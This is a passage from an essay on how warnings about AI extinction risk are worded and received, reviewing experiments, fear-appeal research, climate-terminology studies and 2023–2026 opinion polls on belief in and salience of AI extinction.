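People who had made reducing existential risk their main cause answered very differently. Of the 28 who saw the basic version and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. So when these people say "extinction", they probably mean the loss of everything humanity might have become, while most of the public takes it to mean a great many deaths, only somewhat worse than a catastrophe with survivors.

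Whether the lives of people who don't exist yet should count for so much is a disputed moral question, so the majority isn't making a mistake in arithmetic. Most people also think extinction would be bad. In a separate survey by Schubert and colleagues, 78% of 183 Americans said so. Coleman and colleagues later replicated this finding at a slightly lower level, with 66% and 69% in two American samples and 70% in a Chinese one, but they did not repeat the three-way comparison.

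If these results hold for AI, some softening weakens a warning less than campaigners might fear. Paul Christiano's warning that "most people could die" should alarm the public almost as much as a warning about everyone. Changing "everyone" to "significant harm" is a much larger step, because it removes any mention of the deaths, which people respond to, as well as the lost future, which they tend to overlook.

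### Why people dilute bad news

People water down bad news even when they have no product to protect. Psychologists call this the MUM effect, for "minimizing unpleasant message". *Physicians’ Lived Experience of Breaking Bad News in Clinical Practice* describes how doctors make a diagnosis sound less serious than it is because they fear the patient will lose hope. Messengers also have reason to protect themselves. Several studies found that people blame whoever brings bad news and suspect them of bad intentions, even when the messenger couldn't have prevented it.

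People avoid or soften bad news even when the stakes are tiny. In *Attachment Styles and Communication of Displeasing Truths*, researchers asked people to tell another participant about a poor score in a game. Some avoided the task, for instance by asking whether the researcher had already given the score. Others softened the news by calling the scores irrelevant or adding doubt ("you got 3, I think"), and some lied.

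*Assessor discomfort and failure to fail in clinical performance assessments* gives some idea of which methods are common. Of 50 people who assess medical trainees, 23 had given a trainee negative feedback in the past year. Among those who answered each question, 18 of 22 said they had tried to make the trainee feel better by emphasising positives, but only four of 23 said they had told the trainee just part of the problem. The sample is very small, and people may not like to admit holding something back.

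Politicians use the more common method when they talk about AI. Sunak read out the word "extinction" and then promised peace of mind, and John Kirby spoke of "promise" as well as "peril". Altman's answer to the Senate was closer to the less common method, because he described part of the danger and left out the rest. A chief executive also has more to fear than a doctor, who didn't cause the illness. An executive who says "this could kill everyone" is talking about the company's own work, so listeners would have good reason to blame the executive.

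Small changes in wording can add up as a warning passes from one person to the next. Suppose a researcher tells an adviser that there is a one-in-ten chance that everyone will die. The adviser thinks this will sound hysterical and writes that "some experts fear catastrophic outcomes". The minister, who doesn't want to frighten anybody, tells reporters that AI "carries serious risks". Neither has lied, and each would probably defend the change as tact, but the public never hears that everyone might die. The idea that softening builds up this way is a guess, because the studies of doctors, assessors and game players looked only at single messengers.

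### "Significant harm to the world"

Altman's phrase for his worst fears contains no probability, cause or number of victims. A viewer who knew little about AI would have had to guess all three, probably from the milder harms the hearing had already covered.

That last step is the most important, and it is an inference. Walker and colleagues tested something close to the steps around it. They found that agreeable terms make people judge actions more leniently, especially when they lack details, and that people seldom take such terms for lies. But their participants were judging actions by fictional characters, not a forecast by a famous executive. Schubert and colleagues measured how people compare 80% of humanity dying with 100%, which doesn't show how people respond to a phrase that doesn't mention death. The effect on policy is the least certain part. Coleman and colleagues couldn't change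 people's priorities even by spelling out that everyone would die, so a plainer answer from Altman might have informed viewers without making them demand stricter rules.

An inexpensive experiment could settle how much Altman's vague wording hid from people. Researchers would show one randomly chosen group his answer as he gave it, and another group the same answer with "cause human extinction" in place of "cause significant harm to the world". They would then ask both groups what Altman was afraid of, how many people he thought might die and how likely he thought it was. Which message persuades people is a separate question. The vague phrase hid very little if most of the first group wrote that he feared the end of humanity, but nearly everything if they wrote about election interference or unemployment.

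## Whether naming extinction persuades or distracts

A listener can understand a warning and still do nothing about it. Campaigners who talk about jobs first expect this when people hear the word "extinction", while MIRI expects plain words to make people act. Many critics of extinction talk predict that it takes attention away from the harms AI already causes. Researchers have run many small studies, of uneven quality, on whether stark wording moves people, but have tested whether it distracts them mainly in one large study.

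### Fear in health campaigns

Most research on frightening messages concerns health. A fear appeal describes a threat to change what people do, as when a campaign shows smokers a diseased lung. *Appealing to Fear*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, pooled the results of 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Compared with milder messages or none, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. This is a small effect, close to the corrected 0.22 for framing in moral reasoning.

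Fear appeals worked better when they described a severe danger that the audience personally faced, and when they asked for a single action rather than a lasting habit. They also worked better when they told people what they could do about the danger, but they had some effect even when they didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired.

*The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* describes the extended parallel process model, a widely used explanation of why advice matters. In this model, frightened people want the fear to stop. Some follow the message's advice, which reduces the danger. Others resist the message, which relieves their fear but leaves the danger unchanged. *Misinformation lingers in memory* summarises an early meta-analysis by Witte and Allen, which found that fear appeals can change behaviour, at least when people believe they can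 protect themselves.

*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute among researchers over whether fear works. Opponents argue that frightening messages provoke defensive reactions and succeed only in rare cases. *Misinformation lingers in memory* discusses a study in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

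Attitudes are also easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found larger effects on attitudes than on intentions to get vaccinated. Only one of the studies measured behaviour. It compared flipcharts about tetanus with and without a fear appeal and found no difference in how many people got the vaccine.

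Fear appeals work best when they offer people an effective action to take, such as getting vaccinated against tetanus. A warning about extinction lacks such an action unless the speaker supplies one. People have no comparable way to protect themselves from superintelligence, and writing to a legislator helps only if many others do the same and the legislator listens. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, tries to fill this gap by listing seven projects that ordinary people can help with, and argues that the public as a whole could have more influence than the AI companies. The health research is encouraging for campaigners in one respect, because it finds that fear appeals work better for one-time actions, such as signing a petition, than for habits.

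### Stronger and weaker words for climate change

In a memo that leaked in 2003, the Republican pollster Frank Luntz advised his party to say "climate change" instead of "global warming", because it sounded less frightening and easier to control. He quoted a focus group participant who thought "climate change" sounded like travelling from Pittsburgh to Fort Lauderdale. The memo is good evidence that a political adviser chose a milder term on purpose, but very weak evidence that the term had the effect he wanted, since it relies on one focus group remark for that.

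Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues tested the two terms on 2,267 Americans in a study published in 2011. Among Republicans, 44% said "global warming" was real, but 60% said "climate change" was. About 87% of Democrats believed in it under either name. Luntz's milder term therefore made his own party's voters more likely to accept that the problem existed, perhaps because a cold winter seems to contradict "warming" but not "change". The researchers asked about belief, not fear, so Luntz may still have been right that "climate change" was less frightening.

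Many campaigners and some newspapers have since moved in the other direction, to "climate crisis" and "climate emergency". In *Should We Change the Term We Use for "Climate Change"?*, Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 5,137 Americans one of five terms: "climate change", "global warming", "climate crisis", "climate emergency" or "climate justice". The stronger terms did not make people more concerned or more willing to support climate policies than "climate change" and "global warming" did. People knew those two older terms better, and the researchers recommended staying with them.

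"Human extinction" may have a larger effect than "crisis" because it adds an outcome listeners couldn't have guessed from "significant harm", while "crisis" adds emphasis to a problem they already know about. The climate experiments are a better guide for campaigners choosing between "AI risk" and "AI emergency", and they suggest that this choice hardly matters.

### Which AI harms people will act on

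Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran one of the best recent tests in March 2026. In a randomised, preregistered trial, it asked 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post about AI campaigning, environmental harms scored 100 on the lab's index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. Since the top score was exactly 100, the index is presumably relative, and 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act.

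In the trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This may be part of the problem with naming extinction, because it is hard to be angry with a machine that doesn't exist yet. Jacob Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" gave readers somebody to be angry with, so a message about reckless companies might do better than one about a hostile superintelligence. The trial took place six months before his posts, so it couldn't have measured their effect.

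People may worry most about one harm but act on another. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that AI-enabled warfare caused the greatest concern in Social Change Lab's research, which is probably the same trial.

The LessWrong post finds the same pattern outside the survey. About 300 people attended PauseAI's largest protest to that point, in London in February 2026, while a petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. This comparison exaggerates the difference, though, because signing a petition takes far less time than attending a protest.

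*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which found that jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise Americans, relied on forced choices. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Fifteen times, each participant saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. This is a good way to rank messages, but without a control group that saw no message, it can't show whether any of them works, and even the lowest-ranked message may be effective.

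Three messages are also too few to represent a theme well. A single line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real sharply lowered the average for mental health. One badly written message could have done the same to the average for extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* says in its abstract that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but its detailed results put the theme fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

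Jobs were the winning theme, and people in focus groups cared a great deal about them, but they rarely connected the risk to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs also got a middling score in the British trial. A campaigner who avoids mentioning extinction because it fails to mobilise people can't assume that talking about jobs will mobilise them.

Making job losses seem closer may not help either. According to UC Merced, after their experiment with dates, Menon and Zhang doubted that urgency would raise support for regulation or a stronger safety net.

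### Concern and support for regulation

The results differ when researchers compare an extinction message with no message. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna describes an experiment for a master's degree at Oxford. A control group read nothing, and three other groups of Americans, 1,200 people in all, each read a version of an article saying that AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One version was frightening, one stressed promising safety work, and one moved from fear to hope.

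The frightening article raised readers' estimate of existential risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. It also raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were too small to rule out chance.

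Readers of the hopeful article were more inclined to think regulation would work, which fits the health research on telling people what they can do. Readers also found the hopeful article more credible than the frightening one. Johanna warned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A commenter pointed out that, because the study used only one article for each emotion, some other feature of the articles could have caused the differences.

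Earlier tests also found that reading about the danger raises concern. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, questioned people in the United States and the Netherlands before and after showing them media items about extinction from AI. This design, described in *Paper Summary*, had no separate control group, so participants could easily guess which answers the researchers wanted the second time. In a small pilot by Wilson, people spent about three minutes reading an explanation of superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said their concern about catastrophic risks had increased moderately or a lot, and 56% said the same of their support for federal regulation.

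A longer event moved some people further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk and debate at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% of them lowered it. An audience whose median estimate starts at 50% is very different from the general public, and 93% already agreed that the risk should be a global priority, so the event could do little to increase that agreement.

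These findings are compatible with the British trial. A warning about extinction can make people more worried and more favourable to regulation than if they had read nothing. It can still do worse than a warning about data centres when researchers ask which one would get people to act. The first result is more relevant to legislators who want to know whether voters will tolerate a new rule, and the second to organisers who need volunteers.

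Loss of control is harder to assess, because researchers have usually combined it with extinction or misuse. The Engagious focus groups are the nearest thing to a separate test. In July 2026, Engagious used a script saying that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three men with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants hadn't heard about it, many were horrified, and they stopped treating talk of catastrophe as scaremongering.

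The new script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it left out a weak argument that AI makes people dumber. Engagious therefore can't be sure the Hugging Face story made the difference, though it seems likely. The British and American rankings in which extinction did badly both came before the break-in.

Participants in the July groups supported all six policies that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing, incident reports and a "kill switch". Advocates who want only these policies may not need to convince anyone that AI could cause extinction. A ban on superintelligence was not among the six, and a voter who isn't worried about catastrophe has much less reason to want one.

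The wording of the policy can matter as well as the wording of the danger. In a poll of likely voters, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found that support for AI oversight ranged from 59% to 78%, depending on how the question described the oversight. Support was lowest when the question described national-security testing of the most capable models.

Messages about present harms can also change opinions. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study led by Tabi Ward in which 1,794 people in the US, Britain and Australia read a short story about one AI risk, such as deepfakes or biased facial recognition. Every story increased concern, but stories about a single victim increased it more than versions with statistics. The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one that described an invented future event.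 This suggests a danger doesn't have to exist yet to be vivid, though it would be hard to convey human extinction through the story of one victim.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta showed some of their 2,142 American participants positive messages about AI's effect on the environment. These messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. Voters will hear messages like these alongside any warning, whereas participants in most of the other tests heard only one side.

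### Who ran the tests, and how long the effects lasted

Several of these studies come from people who want the public to take AI risk more seriously. Johanna's study received money from Lightspeed Grants. Staff of the Seismic Foundation wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete* with colleagues from Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and the paper's stated aim is to mobilise the public. Engagious doesn't name a client. Researchers with such aims have good reason to find out which messages work, since acting on a flattering but wrong result would waste their campaign's money, but they also choose which messages to test and how to write them.

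In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding request on Manifund, Social Change Lab had asked for $52,750 to test messages and study past movements. The request lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's recent funders. An environmental funder would presumably welcome the finding that environmental harms mobilise people best, but it may not have paid for this trial, and the lab registered the trial in advance, which left less room to adjust the analysis.

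The AI studies measured immediate reactions, so they can't show whether anyone was still worried a month later. Research on other subjects suggests some of the effect would last. In 2018 Alexander Coppock and colleagues published experiments in which newspaper opinion articles still influenced readers' policy views after a month, though less than at first.

### Hoes and Gilardi's test of distraction

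The charge that extinction talk distracts people became prominent in 2023. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes a *Nature* editorial that told readers to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some of the public also reasons this way. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the most common theme among Americans who rejected the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction was that other priorities mattered more. *Big Bang, Low Bar* asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

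Whether they do is a question that Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, put to 10,800 people. They ran three online experiments, which they registered in advance:

- Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States.
- Study 2, in May 2024, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.
- Study 3, in June 2024, had 4,800 in the United States.

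Hoes and Gilardi recruited everyone through Prolific, a company that finds paid research participants, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. Nobody took part twice.

In each study, one group read five headlines with opening sentences about existential risks from AI. A second group read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines as if for the *New York Times*.

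Participants then rated AI's existential risks, its benefits, and its immediate risks, which included bias, misinformation and job losses. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked how capable AI was of causing each outcome. They realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about impact and about likelihood within ten years. In Study 3, they asked all three questions.

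The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they were testing dozens of hypotheses.

| Rating | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
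|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
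| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, but only one did. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that just missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance after adjustment. The fall did not recur in the larger Study 3, where the published figures imply that any real fall was probably no more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, and every participant in that study rated one statement from each category. Study 3 used only American participants, who rated every statement. Either difference might explain the conflicting results, so it would be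 worth repeating the experiment in Britain.

In Study 1, headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. The evidence for this effect was weaker in Study 3.

Even right after reading about existential risk, participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Yet they rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about the same. Existential harms could kill everyone, so this looks like another case of people failing to register how large a harm is, though a ten-point scale also leaves little room to rate extinction above other serious harms.

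The experiments are good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry and use it up on extinction. They are weaker evidence about what readers would do. Participants in the first study were asked to support and sign a petition for responsible AI, and those in the second were asked about AI policies, but the published article reports no results for these questions. A person might remain as worried as before about biased hiring software but spend the little time they have for campaigning on superintelligence.

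### Newsrooms, research budgets and lawmakers' time

People can worry about two things at once more easily than editors can lead a front page with two stories. Hoes and Gilardi showed each person a handful of headlines once, so their experiments couldn't test what happens when editors, funders and legislators hear about extinction for years and have to decide what to leave out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point in a review of the evidence. It contrasts their findings with the argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented social and environmental harms less visible.

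*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge that extinction talk is a distraction into several claims. Critics have to show that something like hype or the influence of technology executives has grown, that extinction talk caused the growth, and that the growth diverts effort from present harms. The simpler explanation for increased investment, for example, is that ChatGPT attracted the money and faster development then made more people worry about extinction.

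Existential risk appeared in fewer than 3% of the AI news articles that Allaham and colleagues collected, so it can't have displaced much other coverage over the period as a whole, though it could have in a particular week. A fall in the *share* of articles about bias wouldn't prove displacement, because extinction stories may add to the total. If a newspaper goes from 100 articles about AI to 150 and publishes 13 about bias both times, the share drops from 13% to under 9%, but readers still get as many articles about bias. To detect displacement, researchers would need to count the articles about bias before and after an event such as Coxon's resignation.

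It is harder to trace whether talk of extinction has diverted research money from present harms. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that only 3% of the AI researchers it surveyed worried most about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, compared with 11% for malicious use and 7% for jobs. The field as a whole is therefore unlikely to have turned away from present harms, but funders can have different priorities from researchers. In 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, while its research agency put £31 million into Responsible AI UK, which works mostly on more immediate problems. Critics could cite the larger sum as evidence of distraction, but the taskforce also studied misuse, and the two announcements don't show whether the £100 million would otherwise have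 gone to research on bias.

Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from other harms have their best government example in Britain's renamed AI Security Institute, which dropped its work on bias but kept its work on loss of control. However, the stated reason was a focus on security, so the change is at least as much an example of security displacing fairness as of extinction displacing it.

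Elsewhere, lawmakers have dealt with both kinds of danger at once. Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 and, two weeks later, a law on companion chatbots meant partly to protect children. Early in 2026, when more than 100 British politicians had already signed ControlAI's statement, the British government said it would extend the Online Safety Act to AI chatbots. The Contentious Politics of AI Network attributes that decision to the scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. The US Congress made it a crime in May 2025 to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, but it has not passed the bill to ban superintelligence. Legislators might have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction, but so far they have found it easier to pass laws against deepfakes than laws to prevent extinction.

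## What the public believes and how much it counts

Legislators considering a law to prevent human extinction from AI need to know whether voters believe the risk is real and how much it counts when they rank their concerns or choose a candidate. Pollsters call the second of these salience.

The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Jain, the magazine's director of political data, found that 27% thought extinction from AI likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so about 2% thought it likely and included AI, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about one in 18 put AI in their top two. Rounding makes these fractions rough, but people who expected extinction seem to have been hardly more likely than other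 voters to treat AI as a priority.

Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. He compares this with abortion. Overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, was unpopular in advance, but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court had ruled. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take "a crisis" to make AI salient.

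Polls on job loss show a similar gap. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, found that 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Only 30% of workers were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21%. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs within ten years. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27% of workers worried about technology making their own job obsolete.

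Workers can expect job losses without expecting to lose their own jobs, but human extinction would include everyone. So people who think extinction is likely must have other reasons for ranking it low. They may think it is far off or beyond their control, or they may have answered a pollster's question that they had never considered before.

Worries about jobs and extinction don't always rise together. YouGov (2025) found that between March and June 2025, the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race rose, while the share who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell.

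### Why the figures for extinction vary so much

Seven months before The Argument's poll, Yahoo and the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults a similar question and got a figure almost twice as high. According to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI "will destroy humanity". Americans were becoming more negative about AI over this period, so it is unlikely that half of the believers had changed their minds. The wording probably explains more of the difference. "Destroy humanity" could mean the collapse of civilisation, whereas "extinct" almost has to be taken literally.

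"Somewhat likely" is also a loose phrase. In the Yahoo poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it. At least 24% must therefore have said both. They may have meant only that each could well happen. If so, some of the 53% likewise did not mean that they expected AI to destroy humanity.

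Two polls from September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, produced even higher figures. In a survey of 2,064 adults for Politico, described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Quinnipiac University asked about human survival in a second poll, published on September 30 under the same title as the March poll.

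| Poll | What people agreed to | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Yahoo and YouGov, October 2025 | It is somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| Politico, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

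Quinnipiac's statement is the easiest to accept. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can still be concerned that a future system "could potentially" threaten survival, and a threat may never be carried out. Many of the 73% may not have been thinking about loss of control. In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own.

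### YouGov's two polls of April 2023

Two older polls show which parts of a question matter. On April 3, 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility of AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth"; 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. But respondents had just answered two questions that could have put them in a gloomy mood. One was about AI overtaking human intelligence, and the other, about pausing AI development, mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity".

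After feedback on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from April 7 to 11. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about a pause after the questions on extinction. It first asked how likely humanity was to end from any cause within various periods. It then asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes, and asked how concerned people were only if they hadn't called extinction from AI "impossible".

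The result was almost identical, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. So the earlier questions seem to have made little difference, although YouGov changed so much at once that some effects could have cancelled out. The other answers in the second poll varied much more.

| Answer in the second poll | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not call it impossible for AI to end the human race (includes people who were unsure) | 90% |
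| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| At least somewhat likely that AI will end the human race | 44% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that the human race will end, no cause named | 43% |
| At least somewhat likely that the human race will end within 1,000 years, from any cause | 51% |
| At least somewhat likely that the human race will end within 10 years, from any cause | 18% |

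A newspaper could have reported from this poll that nine in ten Americans didn't rule out extinction from AI, or that fewer than half thought it likely. The questions about likelihood and concern produced nearly the same figure for AI, but they measure different things. For example, 62% thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while only 42% were concerned about it. Concern is also ambiguous, because people can answer according to how probable they think an outcome is or how terrible it would be.

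The time span made more difference than anything except the word "impossible". Almost three times as many people expected humanity to end within a millennium as within a decade. The Yahoo statement had no deadline, so one person could agree with it while thinking of 2030 and another thinking of the year 3000.

Naming a cause also raises concern. Before YouGov mentioned any causes, 43% were concerned about the human race ending, but 66% were later concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. These answers make little sense together, since a nuclear extinction is still an extinction. YouGov calls this the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it. The same effect raises concern in polls that cover only AI.

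Comparing AI with other causes doesn't change the 46%, but it puts AI fifth of the nine, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. The figure itself can be lower when people have to choose between causes. Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, and in the first year only 5% picked robots or AI.

The alternatives a poll offers also affect support for policies. In the Politico poll, where the other choice was to carry on developing AI, 48% preferred a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Adding arguments made little difference in YouGov's second 2023 poll, which randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause: one with no arguments, one citing the technology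 leaders who wanted it, and one that also cited their critics. Support was 57%, 61% and 60%, respectively.

### Whether September 2026 changed anything

Pollsters have to ask the same question more than once to show whether opinion has changed, and Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run polling on AI is rare. The best repeated question on extinction comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. Much of the rise among liberals may have come before Coxon's posts.

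Concern seems to have risen faster that month. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from September 18 to 21, found that 53% of Democrats thought the risks of AI were very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. But when Quinnipiac asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, the share who expected more harm barely changed, going from 55% to 53%. People may have become more afraid of what AI could eventually do without changing their minds about how it affects their daily lives now.

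October's polls found plenty of unease but included no questions about extinction. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% held that view. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change.

How important voters consider AI is harder to track, because nobody seems to have repeated The Argument's question after September. The nearest substitute is PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), from the midterm elections on November 3. About four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues combined. AI could have gained several points since June and still have been a minor issue.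 Some voters may also have been thinking of AI when they said "the economy".

Worry about AI is also rising in Britain. The share of Britons who named AI among the likeliest causes of extinction rose by ten points between February 2022 and a 2023 survey, which YouGov ran after ChatGPT had become popular and the Center for AI Safety had published its statement. After the warnings of September 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported another increase in concern. In October, though, Britons worried especially about privacy and trust, and half of them used AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) found more optimism than concern about AI across 37 countries, though worry was high in Western countries.

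### Whether the public must be spared the word "extinction"

Most Americans already tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity, so the word "extinction" can't shock them much, though some people avoid it for fear of causing shock or panic. There is little sign of panic either. In the early summer of 2026, a quarter of American voters thought extinction from AI was likely and still put other issues first. Voters may also take the warnings more seriously than politicians expect. About half of the people in the Politico poll thought the AI leaders who gave the warnings were sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

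But polls don't measure distress, and the 17% who called the destruction of humanity "almost certain" may include people who are miserable about it. A warning from a prime minister might also frighten people more than a pollster's question. These are good reasons for officials to explain the risk carefully, but they don't justify leaving it out.

### Whether the public is already persuaded

The larger percentages are not enough to support the opposite claim, that the public already accepts the danger and only politicians need convincing. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, one commenter argued that people who know nothing about a subject will still answer pollsters, but that their answers don't reflect real beliefs, change easily and don't affect how they vote. Another largely agreed but thought the answers showed that the public would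 be very concerned if AI became more prominent. A third guessed that AI would eventually become a liberal issue. YouGov's figures from 2026 support that guess and also suggest that many people take their view of extinction partly from their political side.

People who say they fear extinction may not be thinking of it as a separate danger, either. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, described superhuman AI to respondents and then asked whether various risks were good reasons not to build it. 66% said yes to the potential extinction of humanity, and 61% to the "transformation of human society and values". The gap would probably have been wider if people had fully taken in the risk of extinction. The public is persuaded that AI is dangerous, but it is much less clear that they are persuaded it may kill everyone.

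### What lawmakers can infer from low salience

A legislator can reasonably infer that few people will vote on AI alone, so ignoring the risk of extinction is unlikely to lose them many votes at the next election. Voters who rank an issue low are also less likely to notice when a bill on it stalls or loses its main provisions, while the companies it would regulate will be watching closely.

Polls show that voters support new rules despite the issue's low salience. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new regulations. A legislator who supports such rules has little to fear from the public, although support for a ban on superintelligence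 would need to be polled separately.

Lawmakers also can't infer that the danger is small. Voters have no special knowledge of whether AI could cause extinction, and when asked for their top two issues, they weigh AI against the cost of groceries, which they pay every week.

Legislators also can't assume that voters will keep paying little attention to the issue. Jain concludes from Roe v. Wade that voters may punish politicians over something they had barely mentioned to pollsters a year earlier. But those voters were reacting after the court had acted, and they could respond at the next election. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to respond, so a legislator who waits for voters to demand action is counting on a smaller disaster to alarm them first.

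## The comparison with "Don't Look Up" and the objections to it

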